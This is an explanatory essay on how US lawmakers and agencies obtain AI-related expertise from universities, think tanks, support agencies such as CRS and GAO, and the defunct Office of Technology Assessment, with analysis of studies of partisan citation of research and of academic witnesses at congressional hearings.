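# How US Policymakers Use University and Think-Tank Research on AI, and What Famous Institutions Add

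## How outside research reaches Congress and the executive branch

The US Congress and federal agencies decide how to fund, regulate and use artificial intelligence (AI), but they employ few technical specialists. Much of what lawmakers and officials know about AI comes from universities and think tanks, and from experts those institutions lend to the government. A think tank is a standing organization that produces research and advice for policymakers. Some, like the RAND Corporation, are independent, and others are part of a university.

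Stanford, MIT and RAND are brand-name institutions, meaning that their names lend weight to a claim before anyone has looked at the evidence. A university center can be a think tank and also carry a brand name. For example, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write reports on AI and national security for officials, and these are published under Georgetown's name. Harvard's Belfer Center works in much the same way.

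### Who needs advice, and why staff are short

Congressional members' personal offices must prepare them to vote on every subject. Committees write bills and question agency heads. Agencies turn laws into rules and run programs. White House staff draft executive orders and coordinate the agencies, often at short notice. All of them need advice on AI, and the personal offices are probably the worst equipped to judge that advice.

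The House has capped each member at 18 permanent staff since 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress is struggling to get its work done*, and many of those staff spend their days answering requests from voters. A study by the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit run by former congressional staffers, found that thin staffing at federal agencies pushes even more of this work onto congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says* (2026).

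House staff grew by less than 5 percent between 1977 and 2023, from 8,831 to 9,247, according to Petersen (2023), *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*. Within that total, staff shifted from committees to members' personal offices, where aides usually cannot stay with one subject for years as committee aides can. An undated R Street Institute commentary, *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*, put committee staff 33 percent below the 1994 level and the staff of Congress's own expert bodies 39 percent below it. No single committee is responsible for technology, so whatever knowledge Congress has of it is scattered.

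In a 2016 survey cited in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023), 81 percent of senior congressional staffers called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, from about 2019, drew on interviews, surveys and focus groups with more than 140 people. It found that Congress is among the most heavily advised bodies in the world but lacks the people to absorb the advice. Some of the participants supply advice for a living, and a university center has its own reasons to think that Congress needs more experts. However, the staff counts, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, support the same conclusion.

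The executive branch has traditionally had deeper expertise than Congress. The Belfer Center's interviewees described agency staff as the real subject-matter experts, whom Congress consults before it drafts a bill. That advantage has shrunk. Federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to a Partnership for Public Service estimate reported by the American Institute of Physics. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) describes how agencies paid people to leave, laid off others, dismissed staff in their trial periods and restricted most hiring over 2025. More than 700 people left the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards, including those for AI.

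### The channels

Congress's nearest source of help is its own support agencies. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from any congressional office, usually by compiling existing research. It has about 600 employees, more than 400 of them researchers, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Research Service*. Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings, reports that CRS told appropriators it sends out about 75,000 custom responses a year. That is nearly 190 per researcher, so most responses must be quick. Part of the CRS budget request would have paid for about five people with AI and data skills. *CRS Services to District and State Offices*, the service's own publication, describes it as Congress's think tank, but it is better to treat CRS separately from outside bodies because it belongs to Congress and takes its questions from members.

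The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works more slowly and in more depth. It audits agencies and programs, often at a committee's request, and an audit can take a year and a half. Congress also had a technology research office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it closed in 1995.

The National Academies are private bodies of eminent scientists that have long advised the federal government. The National Academy of Sciences set up its operating arm, the National Research Council, in 1916 partly for this purpose. Congress or an agency commissions a study, the Academies appoint a committee of outside experts, and the committee publishes the findings its members can agree on. These reports have great authority, but they may well come out after Congress has voted.

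Experts testify on the record at committee hearings. The chair's staff choose most of the witnesses and the minority party usually gets to name some, so an invitation is a political choice. Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* compared summaries of congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021 with the summaries of all earlier hearings on the same topic, to measure how much new vocabulary and meaning each one contained. Academics made up a larger share of witnesses when an issue was new. As the issue became familiar, their share fell and the shares of think tanks and government agencies rose.

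Dye's explanation is that professors and think tanks have different incentives. Peer review rewards professors for originality, whether or not any official cares about the subject, so when a problem suddenly becomes political, some professor has probably been working on it for years. Think tanks depend on donors who want visible engagement with policy, so they tend to invest in an issue once it has already caught on. The witness lists are consistent with this account but don't prove it, because they record whom a committee invited and not why.

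Much advice never enters the public record. Researchers brief staff in private, and some organizations run courses for staff. Wilson (2026), testifying to House appropriators for the POPVOX Foundation, described philanthropically funded staff training and hands-on AI testing, and asked for $1 million to set up a House office that would do such work internally. That training teaches staff to use AI tools in their jobs. Other courses teach AI policy, and their choice of teachers and readings can matter a good deal because newcomers have little to compare them with.

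Commissions are temporary bodies that Congress or the president creates to study one problem and recommend action. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which finished its work in 2021, included technology executives, academics and former officials. Commissions have an advantage over most other sources of advice because their members can give Congress draft legislation, and Congress has already said it wants to hear from them.

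Most think-tank reports arrive unsolicited. Staffers told the Belfer Center that the best outside material was short, timely and tailored to its reader. Journal articles don't meet those criteria, but think tanks are organized to produce material that does.

Policy fellows are experts who work in a government office for a limited time, often paid by an outside organization. The Belfer Center's respondents praised them as translators who could tell an office when a technical claim was wrong. Unlike a report's author, a fellow is in the office when a question comes up.

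### Staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Executive agencies can borrow outside experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. Congress passed the law with state and local government in mind, but GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989) reported that since 1975 agencies had used it mainly to bring in people from colleges and universities.

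eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), part of the online federal code, sets out the rules. Universities and federally funded research centers, several of which RAND runs, can lend staff. Other nonprofits can too if an agency certifies that one of their principal functions is to provide research, advice or similar services on public management to governments or universities. The person must have held a career position at the home institution for at least 90 days, and both sides must sign a written agreement before the work starts. An assignment lasts up to two years, with up to two more if everyone agrees. After four continuous years, the person must return to the home institution for at least twelve months. Either institution can end the arrangement at any time.

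The regulation also lists which federal bodies may take part. The list includes the Library of Congress, which CRS is part of, and still includes the OTA, which closed three decades ago. It does not include members' personal offices or committees, which bring in outsiders as fellows instead.

GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) describes how universities and nonprofits lend experts to federal agencies. Someone on loan normally remains an employee of the university or nonprofit, which keeps paying the salary, and the agency may reimburse all, part or none of it. Borrowed experts can hold real authority. One ran AI programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, and some supervise federal employees. Federal ethics law applies to them, so a professor on loan may not help decide a grant to the university that still employs her. That rule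 covers financial interests and does not prevent experts from favoring the ideas they arrived with.

Such loans are rare. GAO examined the Departments of Defense and Energy, the General Services Administration and NASA, and found that borrowed staff made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce in any year. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, the parts of those agencies that could supply figures borrowed 519 people and lent 41. Nobody has a reliable count for the whole government. The number has probably fallen since, at least at the National Science Foundation, which used the program heavily. FedScoop reported on a 2025 memo in which the foundation planned to cut its temporary staff, including IPA scientists, from 368 to 70. AI was among the fields it planned to protect.

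Even a small number of people can matter if they draft the policy, and agencies tend to find them in ways that favor institutions officials already know. GAO found that agencies filled most placements through existing collaborations or professional acquaintances, without advertising them publicly. Wincott, Jaso Tamame and colleagues (2026), drawing on earlier research, write in *Overton Engage* that prior relationships also do much to determine who takes up formal openings for academic advice more generally.

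### What it means to use research

The sociologist Carol Weiss spent much of her career studying what officials do with research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out her categories of research use, which scholars often reduce to three.

Instrumental use is the kind most people imagine, in which a finding decides a choice. Census counts determine how many House seats each state receives, by formula. Conceptual use changes how someone sees a problem without dictating any particular decision. A staff member who learns that the machines that print DNA for new medicines could also print part of a smallpox virus will probably think of biotechnology as a security matter from then on, whatever bill comes up next. Symbolic use means citing research to defend a choice already made, as when a senator who has promised to oppose a bill sends an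 aide to find a university study that criticizes it. (Weiss herself wrote of "tactical" use for much of this, and other scholars added the symbolic label for evidence that an organization gathers with no intention of heeding it.)

Weiss thought conceptual use of research was the most common kind. Conaway, recommending her 1977 article to educators, repeats its central observation that officials use research to understand a problem more often than to find the answer. Clear cases of instrumental use seem scarce. The National Research Council cites an estimate that programs whose funding depended on evidence of effectiveness made up less than 0.2 percent of nonmilitary discretionary spending in 2011. Weiss did not consider the slow spread of ideas good in itself, and she suggested that it could amount to "endarkenment". Many of the ideas that catch on are oversimplified or wrong, so a study's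 influence does not show that it was sound.

Nathan Caplan argued in 1979 that so much research goes unused because researchers and officials are two communities with different languages and different rewards. Researchers want a reliable account of the world, state it in probabilities and gain by adding complications, while officials want a workable answer to one problem by a certain date, preferably on one page. For example, a careful two-year study of AI and employment that ends with a range of estimates and a call for better data may be excellent by the standards of its field, but it is of almost no use to a committee that votes in three weeks.

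Caplan's two-communities explanation is clearly true in part, but as the National Research Council points out, it yields a long list of obstacles on both sides and no way to tell which matter most. Dye's witness lists also fit it poorly, because they show committees calling more academics on new subjects than on old ones. If academics were simply too hard to use, committees would pass them over on both. Difficult language seems to matter less when nobody else has anything to offer. Think tanks, fellows and people on IPA loans complicate the explanation further, since they work between the two communities.

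### Four tests of influence

Institutions like to claim credit for policy, and officials like to appear well informed, so neither side's account is enough to show that research had an influence. Suppose a think tank proposes that companies should report any AI model they train with more than a certain amount of computation (a compute threshold), and four months later a bill appears with the same duty and the same number. Four tests help determine whether the proposal led to the bill.

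Timing is the easiest test of whether research influenced a policy. The research has to come before officials settled the matter, which may be well before they announced it. Shared details are stronger evidence. Many people may want companies to report something, but an unusual number or exemption that first appeared in one report narrows down where the idea could have come from. A third test is whether there is a record of how the idea reached officials, such as a citation, a hearing transcript, or a person who worked on the report and later on the bill. The last test is what would probably have happened without the research or the institution. Nobody can know this for certain, but earlier drafts, rival proposals, and what officials had said they planned before the report came out help to answer it.

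The bill in the example meets the tests of timing and detail, but that doesn't prove the report influenced it. Both texts may have taken the number from a third source. A friendly aide may have told the think tank what the office was planning, in which case the influence ran the other way. This is plausible if Dye is right that think tanks do best by working on what officials already want. Or the sponsor may have chosen a position first and then looked for respectable language to express it, which would be symbolic use. Even if drafters copied from the report, they may have been in a hurry and borrowed the text to save labor, and without it they might have written the same rule with a different number.

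Asking the people involved is of limited help because, as the National Research Council notes, officials probably cannot draw sharp lines between the ways they use what they know. The tests can also miss real influence. They work best on instrumental use, where a particular decision can be compared with a particular document. A seminar that persuades a committee aide to take some risk from AI seriously might affect a dozen later choices without leaving any text to match.

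## The Office of Technology Assessment and what replaced it

Between 1972 and 1995 Congress had its own office for technical questions of the sort that AI now raises. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied technologies that Congress might fund or regulate, and it worked only for Congress. Lawmakers created it largely because they were tired of depending on the executive branch. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often took expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a long history from 2020. (CRS has an interest in the subject, since Congress has considered giving it OTA's job.)

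### From request to report

A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's governing board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board, but ordinary members of Congress could not. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and it approved the studies and set the office's policies.

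Congress capped OTA at 143 employees during the office's last decade. That was too few to cover every technology, so OTA hired contractors with specialist knowledge. It also convened panels of outside experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. Staff then wrote a report that set out the advantages and drawbacks of each of Congress's options without recommending any. This restraint was probably necessary because the office answered to both parties. A full report often took 18 months or more. OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings, and its annual budget was about $22 million at the end.

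OTA's 1980 study of explosives is an example of this method. Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add taggants to commercial explosives. These are chemical markers that investigators could, in theory, recover from the debris of a bombing and use to trace the explosive through the supply chain. Manufacturers told lawmakers that taggants were costly and ineffective, while police, airport-safety officials and weapons engineers had their own evidence and preferences. OTA worked out which of the disputed questions the existing evidence could answer, such as whether the markers would survive an explosion and what a tracing system would cost. It did little original research. It found that taggants could help the police but raised real concerns about safety and cost. It laid out several options for Congress, which declined to require taggants.

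The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, which argues for reviving OTA, counts this as a success because lawmakers did not have to take the manufacturers' word for anything. The study arrived in time, but any success was modest, because its findings gave some support to each side and the manufacturers might well have defeated the bill without it.

The same article describes a clearer case. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to investigate leaks. Congress asked OTA whether the machines worked, and OTA concluded that they could detect stress but could not reliably show whether lying had caused it. Congress paused the expansion while it considered the evidence. A few years later it drew on the same findings when it wrote a law restricting private employers' use of polygraphs. Both decisions were consistent with OTA's conclusion.

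### Why Congress closed it

OTA had a bad start. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* column had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of seizing control of the office. Some board members had their own aides working there. Erica Goldman describes this period in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that keeps OTA's archive and wants the office restored. She says OTA recovered because the board stopped involving itself in hiring and choosing panels, and because John Gibbons, the director from 1979, stayed out of partisan fights.

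The suspicion of bias never entirely went away. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper that was skeptical of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls that year but accused some of its staff of setting out to discredit the missile plan. Gibbons had three analysts review the paper, and they commended it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense too. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's life and the Senate for most of it, so Republicans had some reason to wonder whom the office served, even though they held half the seats on its board.

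Critics also said that OTA was slow and that it duplicated other agencies' work. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Science Committee, complained in 2001 that OTA's reports often came well after Congress had decided. The complaint about duplication was not confined to Republicans. Jim Sasser, a Democrat who ran the Senate subcommittee that funded OTA, told a 1979 hearing that colleagues kept raising it with him.

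Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised smaller government. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that closed OTA, conceded on the House floor that the office had done a good job but argued that CRS, GAO and the National Academies could do the same work. Amo Houghton, a fellow Republican, proposed to cut OTA's budget to $15 million and move most of its analysts to CRS. Senate appropriators objected that the move would harm CRS, and the final law gave OTA only enough money to close.

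OTA's defenders have a good answer to criticism of its quality. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half of respondents called OTA very useful and none called it not useful, according to The New Republic. The defenders also have a fair answer to the charge of duplication. The National Academies usually try to agree on a recommendation, whereas OTA gave members a set of choices. An Academies study also took about 18 months on average, after six to nine months of contracting. Some OTA reports were early, despite complaints about lateness. In November 2001, after someone had mailed anthrax to the Senate, lawmakers at a hearing cited a 1993 OTA report on biological weapons.

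Goldman argues that few members fought for the office, even though it cost so little, because too few of them had ever used it. Chairs and board members could request studies, while everyone else could mostly just read them, so the typical member's own office lost nothing it relied on. I find her account more credible because she supports reviving the office and has good reason to blame ideology instead, as The Contrarian's *The Senate Cannot Allow Partisanship at the GAO* does. The new majority's wish for visible cuts must have mattered too.

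### What filled the gap

Congress turned first to the National Academies. It usually asked them for about 22 studies in each two-year Congress, but in 1997 and 1998 it asked for 59. By 2001 the number had fallen to about 22. The Congressional Research Service could not establish why. Lawmakers may have wanted less advice or found the Academies too slow and expensive.

GAO came closer to replacing OTA. It began with a 2002 pilot study on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, and had published only 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff. The team had grown to 157 by August 2023 and produced 46 assessments and short explainers from 2019 to 2022, according to Kornberg and Kinsella's report for the Brennan Center for Justice. It also answers questions directly, and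 gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*.

GAO's science team has roughly matched OTA in headcount, but it belongs to an agency of auditors, and its reports have tended to offer fewer policy options than OTA's did. GAO is also shrinking. It escaped a proposed 40 percent budget cut in 2025 but lost almost 200 employees, as FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reported in March 2026. For fiscal year 2027, GAO requested funding for 3,210 employees, about 10 percent fewer than it had at the end of fiscal year 2024. It named science and technology among its priorities, so the science team may fare better than the rest of the agency.

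CRS was unlikely to take over OTA's work. Its analysts mostly answer requests within hours, days or weeks, and the service lost more than a quarter of its staff between 1994 and 2015. In 1999 it moved many of its science specialists into units for subjects such as energy and defense. CRS managers thought this improved their analysis, but Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, thought it diluted the service's scientific expertise.

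CRS has been cautious about using AI to do more with its existing staff. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that the service had tested six language models on summarizing bills and that none was accurate enough. She hoped instead to use AI for smaller steps, such as identifying which bills were about to reach the floor, and to train a model on legislative data if Congress paid for it. Newer models may do better on the same test, but members could not use a bill summarizer to check whether an AI company's safety claims are true, which is closer to the work OTA did.

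Outside groups supply much of the rest through reports, courses and fellows who stand in for permanent staff, and companies send lobbyists. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Meta and Google spent a combined $42.5 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2025, nearly as much as OTA's final budget, which was $45 million in today's money.

### Did the closure make Congress depend on outsiders?

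Major think tanks were active before Congress closed OTA, which weakens the suggestion, often made by advocates of revival, that Congress relies on think tanks and companies because of the closure. Heritage opened in 1973 and the libertarian Cato Institute in 1977. Both grew while OTA was operating, and by 1984 Heritage was influential enough to cause problems for it. Kornberg and Kinsella, who favor more in-house expertise, also say that Congress used outside experts to fill gaps long before the cuts of the 1990s.

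OTA also depended on outsiders. A House subcommittee that reviewed the office in 1978 said it should keep relying largely on outside professionals for its assessments. A professor who today briefs a committee directly might in 1985 have sat on an OTA panel with someone who disagreed with her, while OTA's staff decided what the evidence supported. Congress still needed outside knowledge, but OTA gave it someone to check that knowledge. Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst now at the American Enterprise Institute, similarly told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can help them see what they are not being told.

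Congress also made much larger cuts elsewhere. GAO had about 5,500 employees in 1980 and has about 3,200 now, according to The Contrarian. GAO's loss of some 2,300 people is more than ten times OTA's largest reported workforce, although most of those people were not scientists. Committees lost staff as well. If Congress had kept OTA but made the other cuts, most offices would probably still call think tanks, because most could not have requested a study from OTA.

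The 2016 survey, in which only 24 percent of senior staffers were very satisfied with the expertise they had, is not enough to support the claim, because it came two decades after the closure and no comparable earlier survey exists. In the 1990 survey, staff answered a different question, about OTA. A comparison of think tanks' share of citations in government documents before and after 1995 would be better evidence.

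The closure probably did make a difference on new technologies. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *Congress lost partner in tech policy to its detriment* (2025), says OTA's experts could help Congress understand a technology before special interests formed around it. In 1995 the House Appropriations Committee expected universities and "a variety of private sector institutions" to supply objective assessments instead. Many of these institutions do good work, but they choose their own subjects, and some of their funders care how Congress votes.

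### Attempts at revival

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so in principle it could restart the office by appropriating money and appointing a board. Kosar and Zach Graves argued for this in *Bring in the Nerds*, a 2018 R Street Institute paper. Kosar considers Congress's lack of expertise an old problem. In his view, voters in a democracy rightly send amateurs to Congress, but those amateurs then have to write laws that civil servants would do more to shape in a parliamentary system. He calls GAO's science team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement, and asks why Congress borrows expertise from the technology industry when it could hire its own experts.

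The House voted $6 million for OTA in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had commissioned to study its need for technical advice, declined to evaluate reviving OTA. A member of its panel pointed out that for 25 years Congress had chosen not to revive the office, and doubted that support would last. The panel proposed strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser.

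Versions of that plan still circulate. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, a draft bill, would make GAO's science team permanent by law, and the commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create the adviser's office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* would instead add about 100 people to GAO's team to explain research to members of Congress and connect them with experts.

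The latest attempt to bring back OTA itself is H.R. 10946, which four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, introduced on October 29, 2026. It would rename the office the Congressional Office of Technology and keep the balanced board. Its other provisions seem meant to answer the old complaints. Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to answer within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. The board would try to balance full assessments between the parties' requests and publish an annual report from the director on how many requests each party had made and how many the office had completed. The quick answers should win the office more supporters than OTA had. They would also make its work more like what CRS and GAO already do, so the bill requires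 it to coordinate with both.

The bill does not set a budget for the office. The most recent request was for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. Graves thinks an equivalent of OTA would now cost closer to $100 million a year and would have to suit a Congress whose committees matter less than they did. Six million dollars would pay for a small office that may or may not grow. Congress closed another small agency, the Administrative Conference of the United States, in 1995 and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million. Ten years later its budget was $3.1 million.

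Germany's parliament kept its equivalent of OTA, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Transformer. An office of this kind can therefore finish a study in less than 18 months, at least when it is already running and has staff who can start at once. The study's speed does not show whether it improved any German law.

H.R. 10946 will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the House in the new Congress, as they did when the House voted for the $6 million in 2019, but the Senate would also have to approve the money.

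## What Congress cites and whom it calls to testify

Committee reports and hearing records cite many of their sources, and researchers have begun to trace these citations in bulk. The largest such study is Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, which covers about 2 million documents that US think tanks and government bodies published between 1998 and September 2021. Its data start too late to show whether closing OTA made Congress cite think tanks more. They also end more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so any evidence the study gives about AI is indirect.

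### How the study worked

The documents come from Overton, a database of texts written mainly for or by policymakers. Overton identifies each document's references, and Kim and colleagues matched the scientific ones to a database of research publications. They could then trace citations between policy documents and from policy documents to research. They called a document science-based if it cited at least one scientific publication. This is a low bar, since a long report with a single footnote to a journal counts the same as a thorough review of the evidence.

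The study includes 231 think tanks and 105 government organizations, 30 of them federal. It counts CRS and GAO as government. Its broad list of think tanks includes RAND, Heritage and Brookings, but also advocacy groups such as the ACLU, a consulting firm (Boston Consulting Group) and several foundations. One of the foundations is Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on risks from AI, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

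The researchers first assigned think tanks an ideology using an existing score, which estimates an organization's politics from the positions it took on bills in Congress between 2005 and 2016. They coded members of the State Policy Network, an alliance of conservative groups, as right-leaning. For the others, they searched mission statements for ideological keywords. This produced 72 left-leaning, 49 right-leaning and 104 non-ideological think tanks, which leaves six of the 231 unaccounted for.

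### Whose reports the government cites

The science-based policy documents that government bodies cited came most often from think tanks, while those that contained no science usually came from other government bodies. Think tanks supplied close to 58 percent of the science-based documents that Congress cited. Government bodies relied on think tanks even more for documents that drew on the most highly cited research.

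The comparison covers only think tanks, government bodies and international organizations such as the World Bank, so it leaves out most company and trade-association reports. This matters a lot for AI because the companies that build the most capable models know things about them that nobody else does.

It is also unclear who makes these citations. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, 2025) uses the same database and describes its committee documents as reports and meeting records. The meeting records are mostly hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements. If a RAND researcher testifies and cites three RAND reports, the database may well record three citations by a committee of Congress. Think tanks citing their own work probably account for some of Congress's apparent reliance on them.

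The same problem affects the finding that committees favor think tanks aligned with the majority party. Kim and colleagues estimate that House committee documents were about 1.5 times as likely to cite a left-leaning think tank when Democrats controlled the chamber, and about 20 percent less likely to cite a right-leaning one. In the Senate, Democratic control raised citations of left-leaning think tanks by a similar amount but had no clear effect on citations of right-leaning ones. Since the chair's staff choose most of the witnesses, a change of majority would change the citations in the hearing record even if no member read the reports.

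These citations are also rare. The paper's error statistics imply that about 3 percent of House committee documents cited a left-leaning think tank and fewer than 2 percent cited a right-leaning one.

Even a citation that staff chose is weak evidence of influence. A committee report usually explains a bill that the committee has already approved, so some of its footnotes are symbolic use, meant to defend the bill. A private briefing that changed the bill would leave no citation, nor would the Senate's closed forums on AI in 2023. Kim and colleagues accept this and claim to measure influence only within the network of published documents.

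### How think tanks cite each other

The study also examined about 52,000 citations between think tanks. Left-leaning think tanks cited each other roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. Right-leaning think tanks cited each other a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. Over the period, left-leaning think tanks became more likely to cite each other, while right-leaning ones became slightly more likely to cite the left. Kim and colleagues conclude that polarization increased mainly because the left became more insular.

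I am not sure the figures support that conclusion, because the same gap could appear if left-leaning think tanks published more. Suppose they had published 2.2 times as many citable reports as right-leaning ones, and both sides preferred their own work by the same factor of 4.5. Left-leaning authors would then cite their own side about ten times as often as the other side, and right-leaning authors about twice as often. Growth in the left's share of reports would also produce both trends. The division between the camps is real, since it also appears in a measure that adjusts for how often each side cites and is cited, but it is less certain that the left is more to blame for it.

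When two documents both used science, the odds that a citation between them stayed within one camp were about a fifth lower, even after the researchers allowed for differences between think tanks, years and subjects. Segregation was weaker when the research was more highly cited.

Both left and right turned more to think tanks coded as non-ideological, such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research, but this doesn't mean that science led them to cite each other. If Heritage and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, each cite the same RAND study, they share a source without citing each other. A RAND report can therefore reach readers in both parties who would distrust a report from the opposing camp. OTA also once served both parties, but it answered to a board of members from each, whereas RAND chooses which contracts and grants to accept.

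The study uses "non-ideological" loosely. It applies the label to the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, which most people in Washington would call conservative. Some of the apparent bridging may therefore be right-leaning think tanks citing others with similar politics.

The left-right scale also misses disagreements that matter in AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the Center for Data Innovation, which generally favors light regulation, are both coded non-ideological.

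Kim and colleagues warn that their results are associations, so science may reduce polarization, or less polarized subjects may attract more science. They also found that the pattern sometimes reversed, for example in documents about conflict and war. Much AI policy, including export controls on chips, falls at least partly in that area.

### Democrats and Republicans cite different research

For the *Science* study, Furnas and colleagues compared the research each party uses by tracing about 424,000 references to scientific papers in 49,345 committee documents and 191,118 publications from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. The gap between left- and right-leaning think tanks was more than fivefold. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control,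 it cited science 196 more times on average over the next two-year Congress. The researchers found no similar rise in the Congresses before a switch, so an earlier trend probably does not explain the increase.

The parties also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the cited research appeared in both parties' documents, compared with the 12 to 13 percent expected if party made no difference. Many papers were cited only once and could not have been shared, so the researchers repeated the test on papers with at least two citations. In Congress, 31 percent of these were cited by both parties, compared with an expected 59 percent.

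Part of the difference arises because the parties work on different subjects, but a difference remains when they address the same one. The researchers compared two reports on the minimum wage. The report from the left-leaning Urban Institute cited research on who gains from a higher minimum wage, while the one from the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost only research on lost jobs. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both. A member of Congress who read only one report would be badly informed even if every paper were sound.

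Trust may explain some of the gap. In a survey of about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists, 96 percent of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 percent of Republicans. Sixty-one percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans rated the National Academies "very trustworthy" on policy. People evidently differ in how much they trust a famous scientific institution, but a survey of trust cannot show how they respond to its reports when they read them.

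Republicans cite less science, but they might use more evidence from other sources, such as businesses or practitioners. Furnas and colleagues found no sign of this in a preliminary check of hearing witnesses, but they could not rule out the use of sources that their data do not cover. They also note that scientists are mostly Democrats and may study questions that matter more to Democrats.

A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), found that papers cited by both sides were mostly older and much more prominent than papers cited by only one. Shared citations occurred at only 20 to 25 percent of the rate expected if party made no difference in computer science, and at about half the expected rate in economics.

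The data end with the Congress of 2019 and 2020, when AI was a minor subject, so I would not read the computer science figure as proof that AI research is partisan. The age of the papers seems a bigger obstacle than partisanship. Furnas and colleagues found that research cited by only one party's committees was about eight years old on average, and that less than 2 percent of it was preprints, papers posted before peer review. AI research of that age would now date from 2018, two years before GPT-3. Much AI research first appears as preprints, so committees that want current findings must either use papers that have not passed review or ask someone who knows the field.

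### When committees call academics

Committees often ask such people to testify. Dye counted 22,747 academic researchers who testified between 1969 and 2021. They appeared at 21 percent of hearings and made up 18 percent of the witnesses at those hearings, which works out to roughly 4 percent of the witnesses at an average hearing. Dye also found more academics at hearings on new issues and more think tanks at hearings on familiar ones.

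Dye measured the novelty of a hearing in three ways, each using the hearing's summary from the Policy Agendas Project, which sorts hearings by topic. The first counted the words that had never appeared in an earlier summary on the same topic, as "blockchain" once would not have in summaries about finance. The second measured how often earlier summaries had used the words in the hearing's summary. The third used a language model to compare meanings, so that a switch from "global warming" to "climate change" would not look like a new issue.

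On all three measures, academics made up a larger share of witnesses at less familiar hearings. Each additional new word was associated with an academic share about one percentage point higher. On the measure of meaning, the share was about six points higher at a fairly unfamiliar hearing than at a fairly familiar one. Dye's graphs assume a hearing of the House Science Committee, so the effect at a typical committee is probably smaller. Think tanks' share fell, but only by a small fraction of a point for each new word. The evidence that academics' share falls as an issue ages is therefore stronger than the evidence that think tanks' share rises.

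Dye argues that professors often have a head start because they can build a career on a problem Congress ignores, while think tanks mostly cannot. When the problem reaches Congress, committee staff first look for anyone who understands it, and they will put up with a professor's jargon if they have few alternatives. Professors lose this advantage once many organizations know the subject, because staff can then choose among them for clarity or political sympathy.

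Dye allowed for the committee, the party in charge and the type of hearing, but did not observe how staff searched for witnesses. Staff may also invite professors on new issues because a neutral-looking witness is safer before the parties have taken positions, which would produce the same pattern.

### Witnesses on AI

If Dye is right, academics should have been prominent when Congress first turned to AI in earnest in 2023, and should since have given way to think tanks and government agencies. I have two doubts about applying the theory here. Several think tanks had worked on AI for years before ChatGPT, so professors were not the only experts. Companies, which Dye leaves out of the comparison, had also developed deep expertise for commercial reasons.

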